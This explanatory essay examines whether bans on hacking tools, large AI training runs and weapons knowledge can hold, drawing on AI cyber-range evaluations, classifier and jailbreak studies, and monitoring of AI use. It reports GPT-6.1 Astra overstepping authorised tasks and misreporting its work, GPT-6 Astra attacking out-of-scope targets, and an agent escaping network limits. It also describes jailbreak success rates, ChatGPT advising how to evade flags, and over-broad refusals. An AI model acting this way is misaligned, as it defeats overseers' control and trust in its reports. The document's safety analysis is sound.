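The sufficiency premise is strongest when a ban covers software, because someone who has written a working program has nothing left to build. Experiments are also much less of an obstacle, because a programmer can usually test an idea in seconds by running it. Advanced AI systems and tools for breaking into computers are two such technologies.

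### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack by having them attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better and completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before.

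These networks had no active defenders, and AISI had planted flaws in them for the models to find. It then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
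|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

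This is some of the best evidence for the rederivation premise in any field. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that nobody had written down a route through the network and that the models had no internet access. They knew a great deal about computer security from training but had to work out how to apply it here. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes them forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools. They got immediate feedback because each attempt to get into the network either succeeded or failed, much as the proof assistant Lean accepts or rejects a proof.

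The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and one standard protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or larger budgets might improve them. That is a reasonable claim about what the models can do under these conditions, but the results don't show how often the models would succeed against a company whose security staff can respond. A model that tries a thousand things on a live network may set off an alarm, and AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for that.

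### OpenAI's critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a company policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop ways to exploit them. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

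On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen them in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which recall alone can't explain.

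OpenAI released Astra but initially limited its advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also reached the Critical level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on a company test using browser flaws from the same summer, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A model can reach the Critical level without being able to break into every target. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

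### Whether finding flaws can be separated from fixing them

A narrow ban on hacking ability would have to leave programming ability unrestricted, so it depends on whether developers can separate the two. A security flaw is usually a mistake that makes a program misbehave on unexpected input. Programmers checking the code and attackers both look for that input. A model that can't recognise such mistakes will make them in its own programs and can't fix them in other people's.

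The measurements are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. AISI tracks the length of tasks, measured in expert working time, that leading models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for hacking tasks. Using METR's data, it estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. OpenAI also reported Astra's gains in programming and cybersecurity together. But two skills can improve at similar rates because developers are training both, and none of these comparisons tested whether developers could improve one while holding the other back.

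Long attacks also require abilities unrelated to security. When a weaker model stalls partway through a cyber range, AISI can't always tell whether it lacks hacking skill or has trouble carrying out a long plan. If a developer removed every text on security from the training data, the model would still be able to plan and program, and a model that reasons well might work out much of the missing security knowledge from what it knows about programming. Removing the programming knowledge too would eliminate one of the most valuable uses of these models.

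Separation looks more promising in one case, because repairing a flaw doesn't always require a working attack. A model could point out the mistake and supply a fix while declining to write the program that exploits it. This restricts what the model provides without making it less capable. But defenders sometimes need a working attack to show that a flaw is serious or that a repair has worked. According to Infobae, OpenAI admits that its tighter limits on GPT-6.2 hinder some legitimate research into flaws and make the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Removing the underlying skill would probably hinder more legitimate work than limiting behaviour does. The inseparability premise therefore looks stronger for hacking than for biology, where filtering at least worked on small models.

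### Why hacking tools have no chokepoint

Developers can restrict a model only while they control every copy. Once they publish its parameters, they can't take them back, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The strongest open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, cost roughly $46 for a long run on a cyber range, while comparable closed models cost about $85.

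If the same gap held for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that began in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart found that a later open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models on hacking. Still, even a delay of a year or two would not be a chokepoint like uranium enrichment, because a file takes moments to copy and an inspector has no stockpile to look for.

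A ban on possessing hacking tools is therefore close to unenforceable once capable open models exist. A ban on using them against other people's computers is easier to enforce, because an attack has to reach its target, where somebody may notice it. Defenders can also stop attacks by fixing the flaws they depend on. Sending out a fix costs a software company almost nothing, and attacks that use that flaw stop working on the machines of customers who install it. Defenders with access to the best closed models have some months to find flaws before open models catch up. This lead helps much less where an organisation is slow to install updates or runs old equipment that nobody can update.

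The sufficiency premise is thus nearly right about the tool but overstated about the harm, because causing harm also requires a victim the attack program works on.

### A ban on training powerful AI systems

AI is also software, and many of the methods for developing it are public. A rule against training systems above a certain level has broad effects, but it resembles a narrow ban in form because it forbids only very large training runs and leaves the rest of computer science unrestricted. As with other narrow bans, people may be able to achieve the forbidden result by permitted methods.

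A ban on training advanced AI models is easier to enforce than a ban on hacking tools because training requires hardware that governments can track. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. A government can count chips as they leave the factory and can easily detect a data centre's power supply. Treaty proposals for limiting AI often rely on this chokepoint. Hardware controls work mainly before training finishes, since running a trained model takes far less equipment than creating it.

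Anyone who wants to limit AI by controlling chips has to give up part of the argument for limiting it. If chip controls can stop people from training powerful AI and their downsides are tolerable, the premise that no other restraint works is false for at least one technology, and may be false for others with similar bottlenecks.

### How better algorithms erode a limit on compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it, for example by improving the network's design or choosing better training data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a fixed legal limit on compute allows a system that would have needed *r*^*t* times the limit when the ban began. If *r* is 3, developers can legally build a system after three years that would originally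 have needed 27 times the limit.

Estimates of the rate vary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. The table shows how much the difference matters. Its last column assumes a limit set at one-tenth of the compute that a dangerous system would need at the start.

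| Yearly fall in compute needed | Growth in what a fixed limit admits after three years | Time until the dangerous system fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 6 times | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 64 times | 1.7 years |
| 5.3-fold | about 150 times | 1.4 years |

Neither estimate covers the models of 2026, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which may not improve at the same rate as the ability to do research. A ban could also slow the progress that would make it harder to enforce. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers who can't legally train a large model will have trouble finding out which. But AI systems can increasingly do the research themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its High threshold for self-improvement, meaning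 the ability to help improve AI systems. Permitted models might therefore help people find cheaper ways to train forbidden ones.

Regulators could lower the limit every year. If it had to fall threefold each year, a limit that began at the equivalent of 27,000 chips running for three months would drop to 1,000 chips after three years. The rule would then cover universities and medium-sized companies as well as a handful of giant developers, and inspectors would have far more sites to check. Faster chips would make this worse. Regulators could instead restrict research on training methods, but that would be a ban on knowledge, and such bans are weak because the knowledge can be rederived.

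### Comparing technologies by experiments and materials

Hacking tools and large AI models are both software, but only a ban on large AI models has a chokepoint. Whether a technology needs new physical experiments also affects how easily a ban can be enforced. The table sorts some examples by both properties.

| | Needs scarce materials or equipment | Ordinary materials are enough |
|---|---|---|
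| **Needs new physical experiments** | A country's first hydrogen bomb | A pathogen with properties nobody has produced before |
| **Existing results and computer tests are mostly enough** | A simple fission bomb, a very large AI training run | Hacking tools |

AI research ability weakens a ban on a first hydrogen bomb least, because a violator would need both tests and a large industry. A ban on simple fission bombs depends on controlling materials, and a ban on a new pathogen depends on controlling laboratory work. Controlling experiments or materials offers little protection against hacking tools, which leaves defence, laws against using them, and whatever restrictions AI developers can maintain on their own models.

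These two properties don't fully determine whether a ban holds. The ban on the well-known chemical weapons has held, even though they would go in the same cell as hacking tools, or close to it. Hacking lacks most of what helps that ban, because unskilled people can run a program that a skilled person wrote, governments value the results, and criminals can make money from it.

A technology can also move between cells. Automated laboratories could make experiments easier to run, and better algorithms are already reducing the need for large amounts of compute. If the compute needed for a training run kept falling threefold each year for six years, a run that takes 27,000 chips today would take 37, and a government could no longer find it by looking for a large data centre.

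## AI systems that could help but refuse

An AI system can contain knowledge of how a banned technology works, or be able to derive it, and still not help anyone build it. Developers try to achieve this by training the model to decline, running separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and reserving the less restricted version for people they have vetted. These measures leave the model's general competence intact. If they work well enough without unacceptable drawbacks, the no-other-restraint premise is false, and it matters much less whether anyone can separate dangerous knowledge from the rest.

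### Training a model to decline

Refusal training comes after the model has learned most of what it knows. The developer shows it dangerous requests paired with refusals, then rewards it for declining such requests and answering harmless ones. This leaves the knowledge in the model and changes only how likely the model is to produce it.

Requests with both good and bad uses are hard to handle. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a policy under which the company's models refuse requests that are explicitly about weapons. On subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, the models give the public general explanations but leave out step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting, on the theory that only experts can use the general explanations. By leaving out troubleshooting, the policy withholds roughly the kind of help that the visiting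 designers supplied at Stepnogorsk and that the Soviet plants couldn't get from documents.

One advantage of training a model to refuse, rather than filtering its training data, is that a rule against helping to cause mass deaths can cover a technology that nobody had thought of when the developer wrote the rule. A developer who filters must decide beforehand which text to remove. The chemical weapons ban is similarly broad because it forbids a purpose. The model's rule would still apply if the model worked out something dangerous from harmless facts, provided that it recognised the result as dangerous.

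People can often get round trained refusals with a jailbreak, a way of presenting a request so that the model answers it anyway. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts in one test succeeded against a model with no protection beyond its training. That figure applies to deliberate attacks, not to dangerous questions asked plainly.

### Screening requests and answers

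Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that read the conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic writes rules in plain language, such as that its model Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals. It uses the rules to generate artificial training examples, then trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

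Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper system. (Wei is the Jerry Wei who explained Anthropic's doubts about data filtering.) They made three changes:

- The classifier reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own.
- A cheap check covers all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more expensive classifier.
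- The cheap check is a probe, which multiplies the numbers in the protected model's internal state by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has to calculate those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing.

Anthropic paid outsiders to try to get successive versions to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

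| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The evidence for a large fall in cost is convincing. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running one of its larger models. The system would have refused 500 of every million queries, based on a month in which it ran alongside real traffic without blocking anything.

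The gain in security is less certain, because attackers found only one vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time by luck. There are also harder tests than a paid contest. No contestant found an attack on the two-stage system that answered all eight questions in detail, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across most questions, with substantial effort and automated tools.

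The one successful attack on the final system took 30 hours to find. A group prepared to spend months in a laboratory could spare 30 hours, but many failed attempts give the developer time to notice. At OpenAI, a blocked answer triggers an automated review and sometimes a human one, and the company can suspend the account or tell the police. Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that do less damage.

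Cryptographers have shown that a filter with less computing power than the model it guards will always have holes, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*.

### Wider filters for a stronger model

Anthropic had to accept many more false alarms for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Without safeguards, Fable 5 can hack as well as Mythos, the model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 hands a request to a weaker model when its classifiers flag it as being about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that under 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard. That isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, since a session can contain many queries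 and Fable 5's filters covered more subjects, but users noticed the false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a safeguard in the model's first days.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company began with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 while developing a more precise classifier. Fixing a weakness in the safeguards also tended to make them broader. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's new classifier stopped that technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

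By the next version, false alarms in cybersecurity had fallen by 60%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the fall to a rule change that now lets users look for flaws but not develop ways to exploit them, so a more accurate classifier does not account for the whole drop.

Having a weaker model answer a harmless question inconveniences users, but much less than denying everyone the stronger model would. A less obvious problem is that users have to trust whoever writes the rules. Anthropic at first planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing leading AI models. After an outcry, it agreed to switch them openly to a weaker model. Neither policy had much to do with weapons, and Understanding AI suspected that the company was worried about rivals.

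### Giving vetted users more

Trusted access reduces the harm from false alarms, because a researcher blocked by the filter can apply for a model without it. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic has since set up a biology programme with the US government. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company sponsors access to its GPT-Rosalind model for trusted developers working on defences against epidemics.

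Vetting a few dozen organisations is much easier than checking every user. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. A user's intentions are harder to establish than their nationality.

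Vetting has no error rate comparable to those for classifiers, because nobody can observe 198,000 applications from people who secretly plan an attack, whereas testers can attack a classifier that many times. One dishonest employee of an approved laboratory could get everything the programme offers. The main protection is that such people are rare and that their employers, unlike anonymous users, can be held responsible.

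### Whether restraint makes ignorance unnecessary

In the online discussion of Wei's statement, one participant argued that data filtering is pointless for a system that can do its own research. Even a perfectly filtered model could look up or work out the missing knowledge, so the developer would still need a model that declines to seek it or a monitor that stops it, and with either of those, the developer could leave the knowledge in the training data. Another participant concluded that, with a sufficiently intelligent model, everything would depend on the model refusing to help.

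The argument depends on perfect restraint. If restraint is imperfect, filtering can still help, as it can when controls on web access are imperfect. Suppose, as an invented example, that refusals and classifiers stop 990 of 1,000 attackers, and that eight of the remaining ten fail because filtering has left the model without the knowledge they need. Two attackers then succeed instead of ten. The benefit would be smaller if the attackers who beat the classifiers could also get the model to look up what it lacked.

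Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data matters most where neither refusal nor monitoring is reliable. Someone who steals a model's parameters can retrain it not to refuse and run it unobserved. A model might also act against its developer's wishes, in which case its own refusals are no protection. Wei thought filtering might be more useful against misaligned models, and mentioned that developers might leave out research on AI control, the methods they use to contain a model they don't trust.

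The same argument weakens the case for broad limits on AI. If developers can rely on a system to refuse to help with banned technologies, they have as little reason to limit its general competence as to withhold particular facts from it. The dispute then depends on how reliably the system refuses, and recent evidence on that is mixed.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, so a developer's newer model can be less reliable in this respect.

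The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had problems too. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, it attacked outside software suppliers without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued after the instructions had put everything not listed off limits. In some runs, it wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected that the targets were simulated.

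Neither set of tests measured whether the models would refuse to help with a weapon, and a model that is careless about its instructions could still decline every such request. But the failures are particularly relevant to rederivation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that GPT-6.1 had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and that Jain found it hard to balance this persistence against staying in scope. A persistent agent tries another approach when one fails. If the obstacle is a fact that someone has deliberately withheld, working it out may be exactly what the training rewarded.

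OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a planned product because of it. The tests therefore worked, but the decision was OpenAI's own, and a competitor might have decided differently.

Monitoring also partly succeeded that month. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That delay might be acceptable for a training run, but a dangerous answer can't be recalled once a user has read it, so Anthropic's classifiers check an answer while the model is still writing it.

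### Open-weight models

None of these restraints works once a developer publishes a model's parameters. Users can train the refusals away, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that input filters work only when people use the model through a service the developer monitors. Trusted access fails because anyone can download the model. A company that hosts open models could screen its customers' requests, but someone planning a serious crime could run the model on private hardware.

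Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI put the gap at four to seven months for hacking alone. The length of software tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling about every four months, so the best open model can typically handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

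Restraint by a few leading developers therefore delays the spread of a dangerous capability by about four months on average. An attacker needs only one capable model without restraints, so ten careful developers offer little protection if an eleventh publishes an equally good model. The delay could be longer for a particular skill if developers of open models filter it out. It could shrink if the leading companies paused and the others didn't, but a pause might slow both groups because some open models are trained partly on the answers of closed ones.

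Researchers usually need more than four months to find out how dangerous a model is. For example, the laboratory trial with 153 novices used models from mid-2025, and its results came out in 2026. On Epoch's estimate, open models would have matched those models by about the end of 2025, before the results were available.

In that time, a software company can fix many of the flaws that a new model finds, but other defences take much longer. Nine years after the horsepox work became public, Congress still hadn't required stricter checks on DNA orders.

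## Whether failed knowledge bans lead to surveillance of AI use

If AI developers can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, governments may try to watch what people do with it. The failure of narrow bans could then lead to mass surveillance in three steps:

1. If nobody can withhold the knowledge, someone must watch how people use it.
2. If any user might be dangerous, someone must watch all of them.
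3. If open-weight models let people escape the watch, someone must watch their computers too.

None of these steps follows automatically. The first leaves out restraints that work without watching users, such as control of materials. The second assumes that every user can reach the dangerous capability, and the third assumes that nothing else can stop a person who has an open model. Some kinds of watching also intrude more than others. A classifier that blocks an answer and keeps no record processes the user's words, but no person learns anything about the user. A company that stores conversations, lets its staff read them and passes some to the police intrudes much more.

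### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a well-known argument for surveillance as protection against dangerous inventions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one by luck.

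His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government there might close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would keep guessing at the secret. Some of them would work it out without any help from AI, as would scientists abroad.

The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

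- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom then considers what could stop individuals once mass destruction becomes easy. Secrecy fails because others can rediscover the secret, and controlling materials fails if the ingredients are everywhere. Punishment doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The remaining option is preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing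 an attack.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. He estimated that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

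Bostrom does not recommend building a surveillance system. He regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against surveillance. He concedes that a system kept ready for an emergency would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later switch it on for other purposes. He considers one anyway because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, while the system would take years to build. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking key materials and checking the staff of certain laboratories.

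Bostrom's argument is mainly about catching people who are preparing an attack. Asking a chatbot about a virus is much weaker evidence of a planned attack than actual preparations are, since most people who ask are not preparing one. Monitoring AI use would therefore be less informative than his Panopticon, though also less intrusive.

### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned of the downsides of relying too much on governance. The failures of Aum Shinrikyo's well-funded weapons programmes give his doubt some support. But past inventions are a poor guide to a future one that might be much easier to use.

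*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's paper offers a partial answer, which is that even a large cut in the number of such people may reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose a technology devastates civilisation once the number of people willing to use it passes some threshold. The threshold is unknown but equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 10,000. Halving the number of willing people, say from 2,000 to 1,000, prevents the disaster only if the threshold lies between those two numbers. The chance of that is log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5%. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the group might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

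The rarity of such people is therefore a good reason not to introduce mass surveillance, unless a handful of them could cause the disaster.

The same essay questions the assumption that technology will keep developing. If people could stop the dangerous lines of development, they would need less surveillance. This objection is close to Joy's relinquishment, so it replaces surveillance with a broad limit on development.

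### What AI companies already watch

AI companies have already taken the first two steps in a limited form on their own servers. OpenAI's software flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. A human reviewer then reads them and can report the user to the police if the threat is imminent. Anthropic's investigators also follow outside leads, including from "intelligence partners", according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. In the year to March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking.

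OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which notes that the company gave no breakdown. Child-safety reports are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of the year, all sent to an American clearing house. Much of the difference may come from how often each problem occurs, but child-abuse images are also easier to judge. They are illegal whatever the user intends, whereas a question about a pathogen is dangerous only if the user means to do harm.

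In the same six months, governments also sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 for other information and 28 in emergencies. These numbers are small for such a widely used service, so companies did most of the monitoring in 2026, for their own purposes.

### Five biology cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret the results of this monitoring. It includes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could also support biological weapons.

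| Subject of the research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A classifier blocked the requests, and the platform the scientists were using later sent such requests to a competitor's model |
| Bird flu | Classifiers kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | The work went ahead largely unblocked |
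| Toxins | The work went ahead largely unblocked, and the researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The venom project aimed to find new painkillers, and the bird flu work could help people recognise a dangerous natural strain early. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody the way a comic-book villain would. The company said it erred on the side of caution because missing a real threat could be so serious.

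Even knowing what the scientist intends might not settle the question. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of those who believed this had used a chatbot, a perfect reading of their intentions would have revealed nothing wrong.

In practice, Anthropic could ban the scientists under a simpler rule, whatever they intended, because they were in countries where it doesn't offer its services and had disguised their location. That rule would not cover a scientist doing identical work in a permitted country.

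The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", though some had notable potential for harm.

The bans were only partly effective. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case regained access within days and was using accounts under new identities within weeks. Some of the platform's traffic went through a service that keeps no data, so Anthropic couldn't inspect it afterwards. In several cases, the research also had state support. Reporting a scientist to the local police achieves nothing if the government is paying for the work, so this kind of surveillance works better against lone criminals than against state programmes.

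Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't both allow beneficial research and prevent harm in such fields, because it can't reliably identify the user's intent. The company wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users and to keep enough data to detect misuse. Its conclusion is reasonable given the cases, but outsiders can't check them because the company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and agents.

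### When a company should tell the police

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the attacker the previous June, after an automated flag and a human review, but had not told the police. The company says the information it had then didn't meet its threshold for doing so. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) reports that OpenAI would now refer the same account to the police under its revised rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

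The attacker also had a second account. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT explained on that account how to avoid further flags by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The province, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence. No court has ruled on the claims, and Bruno warns against assuming that a report to the police would have prevented the attack.

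Canada's government had already proposed Bill C-34, which would make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful content and set up procedures for conversations about violence or suicide. The bill had not passed by late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The law firm Osler expects it to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion chatbots (*When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*). British Columbia's attorney general wants criminal law to go further. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

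Several experts quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* see problems with compulsory reporting. The civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes thinks compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Therapists must warn people whom a patient credibly threatens, but Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, points out that AI companies lack therapists' training, licences and strict legal standards. She also expects monitoring software to flag minority groups unfairly because of biases in its training data.

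Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology can't reliably distinguish between a novelist plotting a murder, a scientist studying pathogens for safety and a person planning a crime. He thinks only patterns across several sessions reveal a credible threat. If he is right, companies can't improve detection without keeping more of each user's history, which means some loss of privacy. OpenAI is already moving in that direction, since it plans to make ChatGPT answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs.

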